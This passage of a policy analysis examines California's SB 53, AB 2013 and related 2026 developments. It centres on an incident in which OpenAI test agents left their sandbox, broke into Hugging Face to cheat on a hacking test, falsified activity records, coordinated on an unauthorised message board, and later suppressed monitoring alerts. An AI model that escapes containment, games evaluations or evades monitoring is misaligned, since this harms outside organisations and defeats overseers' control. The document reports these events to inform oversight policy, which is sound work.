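The redacted examples would have changed a reader's view of how well Anthropic monitored its models. SB 53 requires companies to describe their redactions, but this may not help, since a reader could not learn from a phrase such as "details of monitoring failures" how serious the failures were. Outside reviewers with access to the full text can correct the resulting impression, but SB 53 does not require companies to give them that access.

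Anthropic gave METR much more access for its next assessments, published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought that the models in use on 15 July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report, so the company was both setting the threshold and deciding whether its models had crossed it.

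METR also examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and this time it had the right to reveal whether the company had removed anything important. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

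Despite that explanation, a lawyer concerned with accountability could object that the company being judged had decided which evidence the public would see. But a safety advocate who fears a race between companies might want to keep research methods from rivals, and accept METR's word about the rest.

Accepting METR's word is a problem for safety advocates too. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to prove wrong. If only one group of reviewers sees the evidence, other scientists cannot find that group's mistakes or improve on its methods.

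On the outcome test, Anthropic's reports revealed new information, and METR had the expertise to interpret it. METR had no authority to act on what it found, but its criticism had some effect on what the company published. After the May review, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February report. The change in METR's access between October and November also let outsiders learn more. Better reports are only a step toward safer models, though, and Anthropic is not publicly known to have delayed or withdrawn a model because of one of these reviews. Anthropic also chose to publish the reports and admit the reviewers, so SB 53 deserves at most part of the credit.

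### xAI's case against compulsory disclosure

Another California law, AB 2013, may determine how much the state can make AI companies publish. Passed in 2024, it requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train generative AI systems. The first deadline was 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. AB 2013 has no size threshold and covers systems released since the start of 2022, with exceptions for uses such as national defence.

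According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), developers must address 12 topics, including where their training data came from, roughly how much there was, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether it contained copyrighted or personal material. The California law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair competition.

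The first summaries were very broad. Popular AI found that OpenAI had grouped its data into sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and had said it began collecting data around 2018. An illustrator cannot learn from this whether the company used a particular drawing, and a researcher cannot easily use it to trace a bias in the model, which was one of the reasons Bender and Gebru had asked for documentation in 2021. On the outcome test, a company can comply with AB 2013 while telling its critics almost nothing new.

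xAI sued in December 2025 to stop California enforcing the law against it. In the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Its case has three parts:

- **Trade secrets.** Information about training data is valuable because rivals do not have it. xAI argues that forcing a company to reveal it amounts to taking property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids.
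- **Free speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI argues that the state is compelling it to speak about how it builds its Grok models.
- **Vagueness.** xAI argues that the law does not make clear how much detail a company has to give.

The trade secrets argument describes a real danger, because a rival could save money by learning which data was worth collecting. But a company has to show the court what its secret is. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, and PPC Land reported that xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes that he ruled only on the claim as xAI had pleaded it, so a company with more specific evidence might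 do better.

The free-speech argument depends largely on how strictly a court examines the law. Under "strict scrutiny", which few laws survive, California would have to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely tailored to it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, explained that Bernal instead treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a product. He therefore applied "intermediate scrutiny", which requires only an important interest and a looser fit, and found that xAI was unlikely to win.

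xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California's lawyers replied that the summaries were factual information about a product, which helps people compare systems and judge their limitations. When the court heard the case on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, so developers still had to comply. Even a win for xAI at this stage would only suspend enforcement against it while the main case continued.

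This lawsuit has drawn an alliance similar to the one behind SB 53. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a group of lawyers concerned with safety, filed a brief supporting AB 2013 with 28 scholars and civil society groups, according to S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). Columbia University's Knight Institute defended transparency laws on free-speech grounds in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argued that large technology companies control the information about their own systems, and that disclosure helps people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

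Lawfare warned that the court's choice of test could affect other AI transparency laws. SB 53 may be more vulnerable to challenge than AB 2013 in one respect, because AB 2013 asks for facts such as the size and source of a dataset, while a safety framework also contains the company's opinions about which risks are serious and which are acceptable. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, because the state was compelling them to express views on controversial subjects. A developer could make a similar argument about catastrophic risk. California could reply that a framework describes how a company makes a product it sells, and that the company chose most of the contents. This defence would be weaker if the state started requiring the detailed judgements about danger that safety advocates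 most want.

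## July and August 2026: the Hugging Face breach and the report no state law clearly required

California's incident reporting rules had been in force for six months when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach.

### How the breach became public

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had spent a weekend inside part of its production systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as a system of autonomous AI agents, programs that carry out long series of actions without a person directing each one. The company had found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models and datasets its users download. It had told law enforcement about the attack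 and did not know which AI model the attack used.

On 20 July, a day after a security alert on its own network, OpenAI worked out that its models were responsible for the breach, and it announced this on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). The models had been taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity so that it could measure the most they could do. They were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them cheat on the test.

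In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), an internal team had already noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after heavy agent activity caused an outage. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board, and the hacking tests resumed.

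Other developers soon made similar disclosures. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during tests, according to the California State Assembly's background paper *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed a fourth by 9 September. Meta's first case was public by 10 August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Mission Local reported that Reuters had also linked OpenAI's agents that month to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

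### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires a report only if an event fits one of four categories, and the New York and Illinois laws define them the same way. In July, when OpenAI had published only its first account of the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena compared the breach with each category. They concluded that three clearly did not apply and that the fourth was doubtful.

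The first category covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". Nobody was hurt, so the category would not apply even if the agents had copied a model.

The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials, but nobody has suggested that this cost close to $1 billion.

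The third is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". OpenAI had lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but this category also requires death or injury, a condition that *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes was added by late amendments to the bill. Without it, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it had nothing to report.

Only the fourth category can apply when nobody has been harmed. Under the text the California Legislature enacted, an event qualifies only if a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in doing so shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

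**Deception.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to cheat on a test. Arnold and Llerena thought this might be deception, or might only show that the models had used every means they could find. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues later found that some had. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 records of their activity, though all of these looked like small trials. Their written reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the software that scored the test and had no particular interest in fooling people. A lawyer for the state could argue that deceiving the scoring software meant deceiving the developer, because the software belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that cheating on a test is different from subverting a company's monitoring.

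KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The exclusion covers only tests designed to get a model to deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking skill. It also would not cover the message board's first appearance in May, because that happened during training.

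Arnold and Llerena considered catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet. The damage was limited and far from mass casualties, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to raise the risk a little. One of the outside investigators was more alarmed, calling the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. OpenAI also called it a "warning shot", for itself and for the world. OpenAI's public warning weakens any argument that the risk has not materially increased.

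The argument that a report was required was therefore stronger by the end of August than in July, but a court could still have ruled either way. Changing one fact at a time shows how much the answer depends on the laws' exact wording.

| If everything else stayed the same, but... | Would OpenAI have had to report? |
|---|---|
| The agents disrupted a hospital's computers and one patient was injured | Yes, under the third category |
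| The attack caused $1.1 billion in damage | Yes, under the second |
| The attack caused $900 million in damage | Not under the second; the fourth would still be in dispute |
| The agents also copied OpenAI's model weights, and nobody was hurt | Not under the first; the fourth would still be in dispute |
| The agents falsified records to mislead OpenAI's security staff | Probably, if the state could also show a material increase in catastrophic risk |
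| The agents took control of a power grid but did no damage | Probably, if the state could also show deception |
| OpenAI had designed the test to see whether its models would deceive it in this way | No |

A developer might therefore not have to report a model that openly took over a power grid, because the model had deceived nobody. Safety advocates would then miss a critical warning, and lawyers would have no breach of duty to pursue.

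### The hearing on 10 August

Three weeks after OpenAI's announcement, two California State Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, who runs the Homeland Security Division of Cal OES, agreed with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). She had asked whether any reports had come in through the state's portal. Snow did not answer that question, but said Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic. He acknowledged that the state had learned of the summer's incidents because the companies chose to disclose them.

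A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible as a general rule. A witness from Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, told the same hearing that the company blocks nearly 31 billion attacks a day, and no state office could read reports on even a tiny fraction of them. But the rule does not explain why this breach should be exempt. Snow himself described the summer's cases as the first publicly confirmed instances of frontier models breaking into uninvolved companies' live systems on their own.

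The public discussion also largely overlooked deception, the category most likely to apply. When Bauer-Kahan listed the law's thresholds, she mentioned deaths, injuries and $1 billion in damage, and the Assembly's background paper described only incidents that cause those harms. Snow did not explain whether Cal OES had considered deception. It may have done so privately, but legislators had no reasoning to examine if they wanted to test its conclusion.

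OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, said he could not legally classify the breach until the company finished its investigation. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, and Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, asked whether the law's computing threshold was still right. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models, so Anthropic would have had no duty to report that model's conduct even if it had injured someone.

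The state's response did poorly on the accountability test. No law clearly required OpenAI to report the breach, and SB 53 gave Cal OES no power to make the company explain it. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applied to what OpenAI chose to publish, so the Attorney General could have acted if OpenAI had lied about that risk. He had no similar way to penalise the company for staying silent unless he could show that the breach was a critical safety incident. He did announce his own investigation.

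### Would SB 1047 or the European rules have covered it?

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the breach, and he is probably right. The bill's final text treated an event as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request or a critical failure of the developer's controls. The event did not have to involve deception or injury. OpenAI could still have argued that the breach had not demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

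A report under SB 1047 might have added little by itself. If the 72-hour deadline had run from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July, two days after it told the public. The bill's other duties could have mattered more. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed to its audits and its required safeguards against loss of control. An auditor might have asked about the warning signs in May, although nobody can know whether the first annual audit would have come in time.

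The European code of practice, which OpenAI had signed, does not require an injury either. Its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, counted from 20 July, would have expired on 25 July. But the AI Act exempts some research and testing, and OpenAI could argue that the exemption applies because an internal prototype did nearly all the damage. The AI Office could answer that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on the market, was also involved. The question had not been settled by early December.

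### What the state would have learned

If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI could have given Cal OES every item the law requires in a few sentences. It could have written that on 20 July it discovered that models in an internal test had broken into another company's systems, that they had deceived their developer in doing so, and that the incident involved internal use.

An official would need to know much more to judge the danger. Arnold and Llerena listed questions that a report would leave open, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar before. If the environment was weak, the escape would suggest that OpenAI had been careless, but a strong environment would be more worrying because better-run companies might have the same problem.

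The report would also have come late, since fifteen days from 20 July was 4 August, two weeks after the public announcement. It would have been confidential, so other developers could not have learned from it. The measure would therefore have failed the outcome test even with full compliance.

OpenAI's public announcement was more effective. Guru told legislators that the announcement had prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. Anthropic found its three intrusions, stopped the tests involved, notified the organisations and later kept its evaluations off the open internet. This took nine days. No law clearly required OpenAI's announcement, which is the clearest case that summer of a disclosure leading another developer to find and fix a danger.

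But OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be open. Hugging Face had already published its account and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI could expect investigators to trace the attack eventually. The German website case is less reassuring, because the public learned of OpenAI's connection to it from journalists about four months later.

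Even after the announcement, OpenAI decided what to release and when. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the breach because the investigation was continuing, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The company promised a technical report without giving a date, and published it on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement. That was not slow for a complicated investigation, and the report was far more detailed than anything SB 53 would have required. Bauer-Kahan similarly said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts would probably help the state more than reports under the law.

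### What OpenAI allowed outsiders to examine

Lindsay assured legislators that outsiders were checking OpenAI's work. OpenAI had brought in the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike and invited METR and Redwood Research to examine how the models behaved. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

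OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the design of the test had contributed

These are mostly questions about the models. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. It also left out how the behaviour had developed in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

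OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. These dates excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own network, which continued until 19 July.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except for a general description of the terms. The investigators could say whether it had removed anything important, and they said it had not, except where noted. They could not run new experiments on the main model. They also had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse much of it. They admitted they could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

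The inquiry was still valuable to safety advocates. Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and revealed a degree of cooperation between agents that OpenAI's first statement had not mentioned. OpenAI twice invited them back when they needed more data. They called the inquiry an excellent precedent. A developer worried about its own agents could learn a good deal from it.

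The inquiry did much less for accountability. Calvin praised it but said it hardly touched OpenAI's "organizational failures" and left open what the company knew and when. In Bovens's terms, the investigators were a weak forum, because they could judge the models' conduct but had agreed in advance not to judge the company's. Mission Local reported that members of Congress who asked OpenAI for key records had little success.

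### Proposals for a better reporting law

Arnold and Llerena proposed that the law require developers to report accidents and some events that reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. These events would include model theft, loss of control, unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. They argued that this would not be too burdensome as long as each report was short.

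The main drawback of a broad rule is the volume of reports. If, for illustration, one in 100 of Anthropic's 141,000 test records contained some minor rule-breaking by a model, the rule could produce about 1,400 reports, of which three would concern a real intrusion. A word like "unexpected" would also be hard to enforce, because the state would have to prove what the company had expected. Legislators could instead require a report whenever a model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission. That rule would have covered the intrusions disclosed that summer without any dispute over deception. But it could have missed the unauthorised message board in May, when a warning might have been most useful.

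A second proposal would give the state a better view of unreleased models. In August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for events such as break-ins while models are being trained and tested. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI's own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that similar costs could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he thought the protections might be needed anyway. The state could apply the duty only to large developers, but that would exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

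Coverage of unreleased models can also discourage companies from looking for problems. SB 53 requires confidential summaries only of assessments that a company has made, so a company that makes fewer assessments has less to report. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the assessments, and reports at regular intervals so that companies do not rush them before a launch.

They also wanted an agency to be able to revise the list of reportable events. The agency could then add new dangers to the list without waiting for the legislature, and drop events that had become familiar. But companies would be less certain of their duties, and officials might stretch the law beyond what legislators had agreed to. For now, Snow could only promise that Cal OES would work with the Legislature if the thresholds needed to change.

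Investigative powers would do the most for accountability, because officials could demand answers to the questions that the outside inquiry could not pursue. But they would be expensive to use well. Wijk and colleagues estimated that they used about $400,000 in computing credits in six days, and few other people have the skills for such work. Questions from officials could also distract engineers who are still trying to stop an attack. Arnold and Llerena suggested that companies send a brief notice at first and the details once the emergency is over.

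To encourage candour, they suggest letting companies combine reports and remove names. This might divide safety advocates and lawyers. A safety advocate could accept it, since other developers can learn from a fault without knowing whose it was, but a lawyer concerned with accountability needs to know which company failed and when.

Arnold and Llerena also wanted states to share reports with the federal government, which has more expertise in national security. They noted that the AI Act allows the EU to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. Wider sharing raises the chance of a leak, and a leaked description of an unrepaired weakness would be valuable to criminals.

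If California had required near-miss reports within 15 days, and the internal team's observations in late May had counted as discovery, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 June at the latest, 25 days before its agents found working Hugging Face credentials. Cal OES could not have ordered the company to stop testing, but someone at OpenAI would have had to explain the message board in writing. The leaders who dealt with the outage on 5 July might then have known about it before the tests resumed. The Attorney General would have had a dated record of what the company knew when it restarted the tests.

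## September to December 2026: lawsuits, audits and the strain on the agreement

By early September 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. He did not need an incident report under SB 53 to do so, because his office can investigate any business it suspects of breaking state law and can subpoena documents or testimony. He was also watching whether the rest of the industry obeyed state laws on consumer protection, data security and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

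Bonta had already dealt with OpenAI in 2025, when he cleared its for-profit restructuring in return for binding commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. In May 2026, two months before the breach, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations wrote to ask him to revisit that deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). An affiliate of the Economic Security Project had sponsored SB 53, so some of the people behind the disclosure law were already pressing him to act against OpenAI by other means.

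### The case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In the complaint he filed in San Francisco on 16 November, he says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He accuses it of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

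OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without details, because a loss of control could mean anything from an agent opening a forbidden file to attacking another company. The public learned the number only through the lawsuit, after eleven months of compulsory transparency had failed to reveal it.

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in any industry. It also cites a law that lets public officials ask a court to end a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a whole community, such as a factory poisoning a river. The title page does not cite SB 53. Bonta can sue under both laws without first showing that OpenAI broke SB 53, but SB 53 could still come into the case indirectly, because the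 state can treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

The older laws also offer him stronger remedies. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations could match one maximum fine under SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted each person misled as a separate violation, so a false statement that misled 10,000 people could bring penalties of $25 million. Court orders may matter more than fines, which are all that SB 53's penalty clause provides for. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

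Much of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI. In early October the company disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Boone noted that Bonta cites both. Bonta bases his claim that OpenAI deceived the public on the contrast between the company's assurances about secure test environments and what it later admitted about them.

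Bonta uses safety advocates' arguments too. He quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In 2021 a state prosecutor would probably not have put such a forecast in a complaint about business practices. But Bonta also calls the attack foreseeable and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI systems, since it is easier to blame a company for a predictable accident than for a surprising one.

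OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the breach, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He added that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to.

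Pusateri is right that OpenAI published a lot, but OpenAI had helped to set the limits of the outside inquiry, and it has much less control under a subpoena. His point about other laboratories works better as a complaint about fairness than as a defence, because a company that endangers the public is not excused by its rivals doing the same.

Proving a public nuisance may be harder than proving deception. The known damage at Hugging Face was limited, so the state has to show that the danger to the public is substantial and continuing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the complaint raises the prospect of agents interfering with power grids and hospitals. The complaint also alleges attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health records. OpenAI could answer that its new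 safeguards have removed the danger.

For a lawyer concerned with accountability, the case supplies what SB 53 lacked in August, because Bonta can demand an explanation, a judge can rule on it, and OpenAI may have to pay or change how it tests models. In a newsletter quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Bonta said he had sued OpenAI "to hold it accountable". By early December, no court was known to have ruled on any of his claims.

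### When disclosure becomes evidence

Other developers could learn from the lawsuit that a company can be sued for testing dangerous models carelessly, and that plaintiffs can cite the company's own research reports in the complaint.

An invented example shows when the second lesson would outweigh the first. Suppose a developer finds that agents in a test have been reaching the internet without permission but have not broken into anyone's systems. Its lawyers think that publishing this carries a 10 per cent chance of a lawsuit costing $100 million, an expected cost of $10 million. If the company says nothing, outsiders have a 2 per cent chance of finding out. Even if a cover-up doubled the cost of the lawsuit to $200 million, the expected cost of silence would be only $4 million. Now suppose the agents have broken into another company, which is already investigating. The chance of discovery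 might be 90 per cent, and the expected cost of silence would be $180 million, far more than the $100 million the developer would lose if a prompt admission were certain to bring a lawsuit.

Liability can therefore encourage companies to disclose harm that someone else would trace to them, but discourage them from disclosing near misses that only they have seen. Safety advocates particularly want to hear about near misses, because other developers can still act on them.

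Lawyers fairly reply that lawsuits can expose what a company would rather hide, as they did with tobacco. OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control became public through an investigation, and nobody knows whether the company would have published it otherwise. The threat of a lawsuit also didn't stop OpenAI from releasing its October and November findings while Bonta was investigating. But OpenAI released them before he used them in court, and the next company to find a similar fault may be less willing to publish it, knowing that he did.

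### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low air traffic control had cleared them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

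In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report such near misses and promised leniency. Many pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what went wrong. At least two analysts read it, and they may phone the reporter for more detail. NASA then removes details that could identify the people involved and can add the report to a searchable public database. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

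The legal protection has two parts. The FAA may not use a report to punish anyone, though this promise does not cover accidents or crimes. The FAA may still learn of a violation in another way, such as from radar records. It can then put the violation on the pilot's record, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
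- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

NASA has received about two million reports since 1976, and roughly 100,000 a year recently. Denmark offers better evidence that the protection itself makes people report. In 2001 its parliament passed a law giving air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment. Peter Nørbjerg, who worked for the country's air traffic control company, later said that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The number of incidents can hardly have grown 65-fold in a year, so nearly all the increase must have come from incidents that controllers would previously have kept quiet about.

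It is harder to show that the reports prevent accidents. Flying on US airlines has become much safer since 1976, but in that time airlines also installed systems that warn pilots of nearby aircraft and rising ground, and training improved. NASA warns researchers not to use its database to measure how often a problem happens, because reporting is voluntary. Someone who has broken a rule also has more reason to file than someone who has noticed a hazard.

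Reports can also fail to prompt action in time, even when protection helps people make them. In November 2018, a few weeks after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, a US captain complained to NASA that the aircraft's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Other pilots reported problems with the same model. The FAA did not ground it until March 2019, after a second crash had killed 157 people in Ethiopia.

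### Confidential near misses and public reports of harm

Cal OES keeps incident reports from the public but can pass them to other state agencies, possibly including the one that sues developers. A developer that reports an incident therefore gets little protection from enforcement, and other developers get no warning. NASA's arrangement is almost the reverse, since it withholds names from the agency that punishes pilots and lets everyone else learn from the reports.

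One system could serve both aims if it treated near misses and harm differently, as aviation does. The table applies that idea to AI.

| What happened | Who would learn of it | Could the state use the report against the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet without permission but enter nobody's systems | A technical body with no power to punish, which warns other developers without naming the company | No |
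| Agents break into an outside company | The enforcing agency, the victim and the public | Yes |
| Managers know of the first problem and restart the test without fixing it | The enforcing agency, if it investigates | No, but it could prove the decision from other evidence |
| The company hides a near miss that it had to report | The enforcing agency, perhaps from an employee | There would be no report, and the company would have no protection |

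Under these rules, OpenAI would have reported the unauthorised message board in confidence in late May, and Anthropic could have searched its own test records two months sooner. The Hugging Face breach would still have been public, and Bonta could have sued over it. He could also have asked why testing resumed in July, because the shield would cover the report but not the company's later decisions.

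Lawyers would still lose evidence. A confidential report from May might be the best proof of what OpenAI knew, and Bonta would have to establish the same facts from internal messages and sworn testimony. In lawsuits for damages, US aviation law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence, but the facts its investigators collected are generally available. An AI law could make a similar compromise by letting a court see records of what the agents did while protecting a company's frank analysis of why it failed to stop them.

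Aviation is an imperfect model for three reasons. First, removing names protects a pilot because there are hundreds of thousands of others, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a knowledgeable reader could often guess which one had filed a report. A promise not to punish would therefore protect developers more than anonymity would. Second, a pilot has a strong personal reason to avoid the next crash, whereas a developer may gain from testing quickly while outsiders bear much of the risk. Companies should therefore get narrower immunity than pilots, and perhaps individual employees should get the fullest protection. Third, an FAA inspector can usually tell whether an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude, but it may take weeks to establish whether a model deceived its developer, so companies and officials would argue about which kind of report an event required.

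### From published plans to outside checks

Because of the summer's incidents, several people who had settled for disclosure concluded that it was not enough. OpenAI was among the first to say so, when it asked in August for compulsory monitoring of models during training and testing.

There is some basis for the suspicion that this would burden OpenAI's rivals. If adequate monitoring cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.25 per cent of revenue from a company earning $20 billion and 10 per cent from one earning $500 million. But that does not make the request wrong, because a small developer's agents could break into a hospital as easily as a large developer's, and OpenAI would have to follow the rule too. Legislators could judge the rule by whether such monitoring would have caught the agents in May, and could help smaller companies pay for the monitoring.

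In September, Governor Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI companies. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying "independent verification organisations", which would review models for safety risks and recommend how to reduce them. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. These auditors would assess whether an AI system complied with state law, which is the question that concerns lawyers. Verification organisations would assess whether a model was dangerous, which it can be even if its developer has followed every law.

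Certifying checkers does not by itself oblige anyone to hire them. On 18 September, in the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom asked state agencies whether the law should go further. He gave them until 16 November to recommend whether the state should:

- place verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories for periodic audits
- require independent checks of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file
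- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, and have a verification organisation confirm regularly that it works
- add loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer to the list that developers must report.

The last item would close the gap that let the Hugging Face breach go unreported. The third, the kill switch, was a reversal for Newsom. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, pointed out that it came from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

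The recommendations came out on 18 November and went beyond his questions. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies. Developers should have their models independently tested throughout training, development and deployment, report more kinds of incident, and have verified plans for containing a model or shutting it down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

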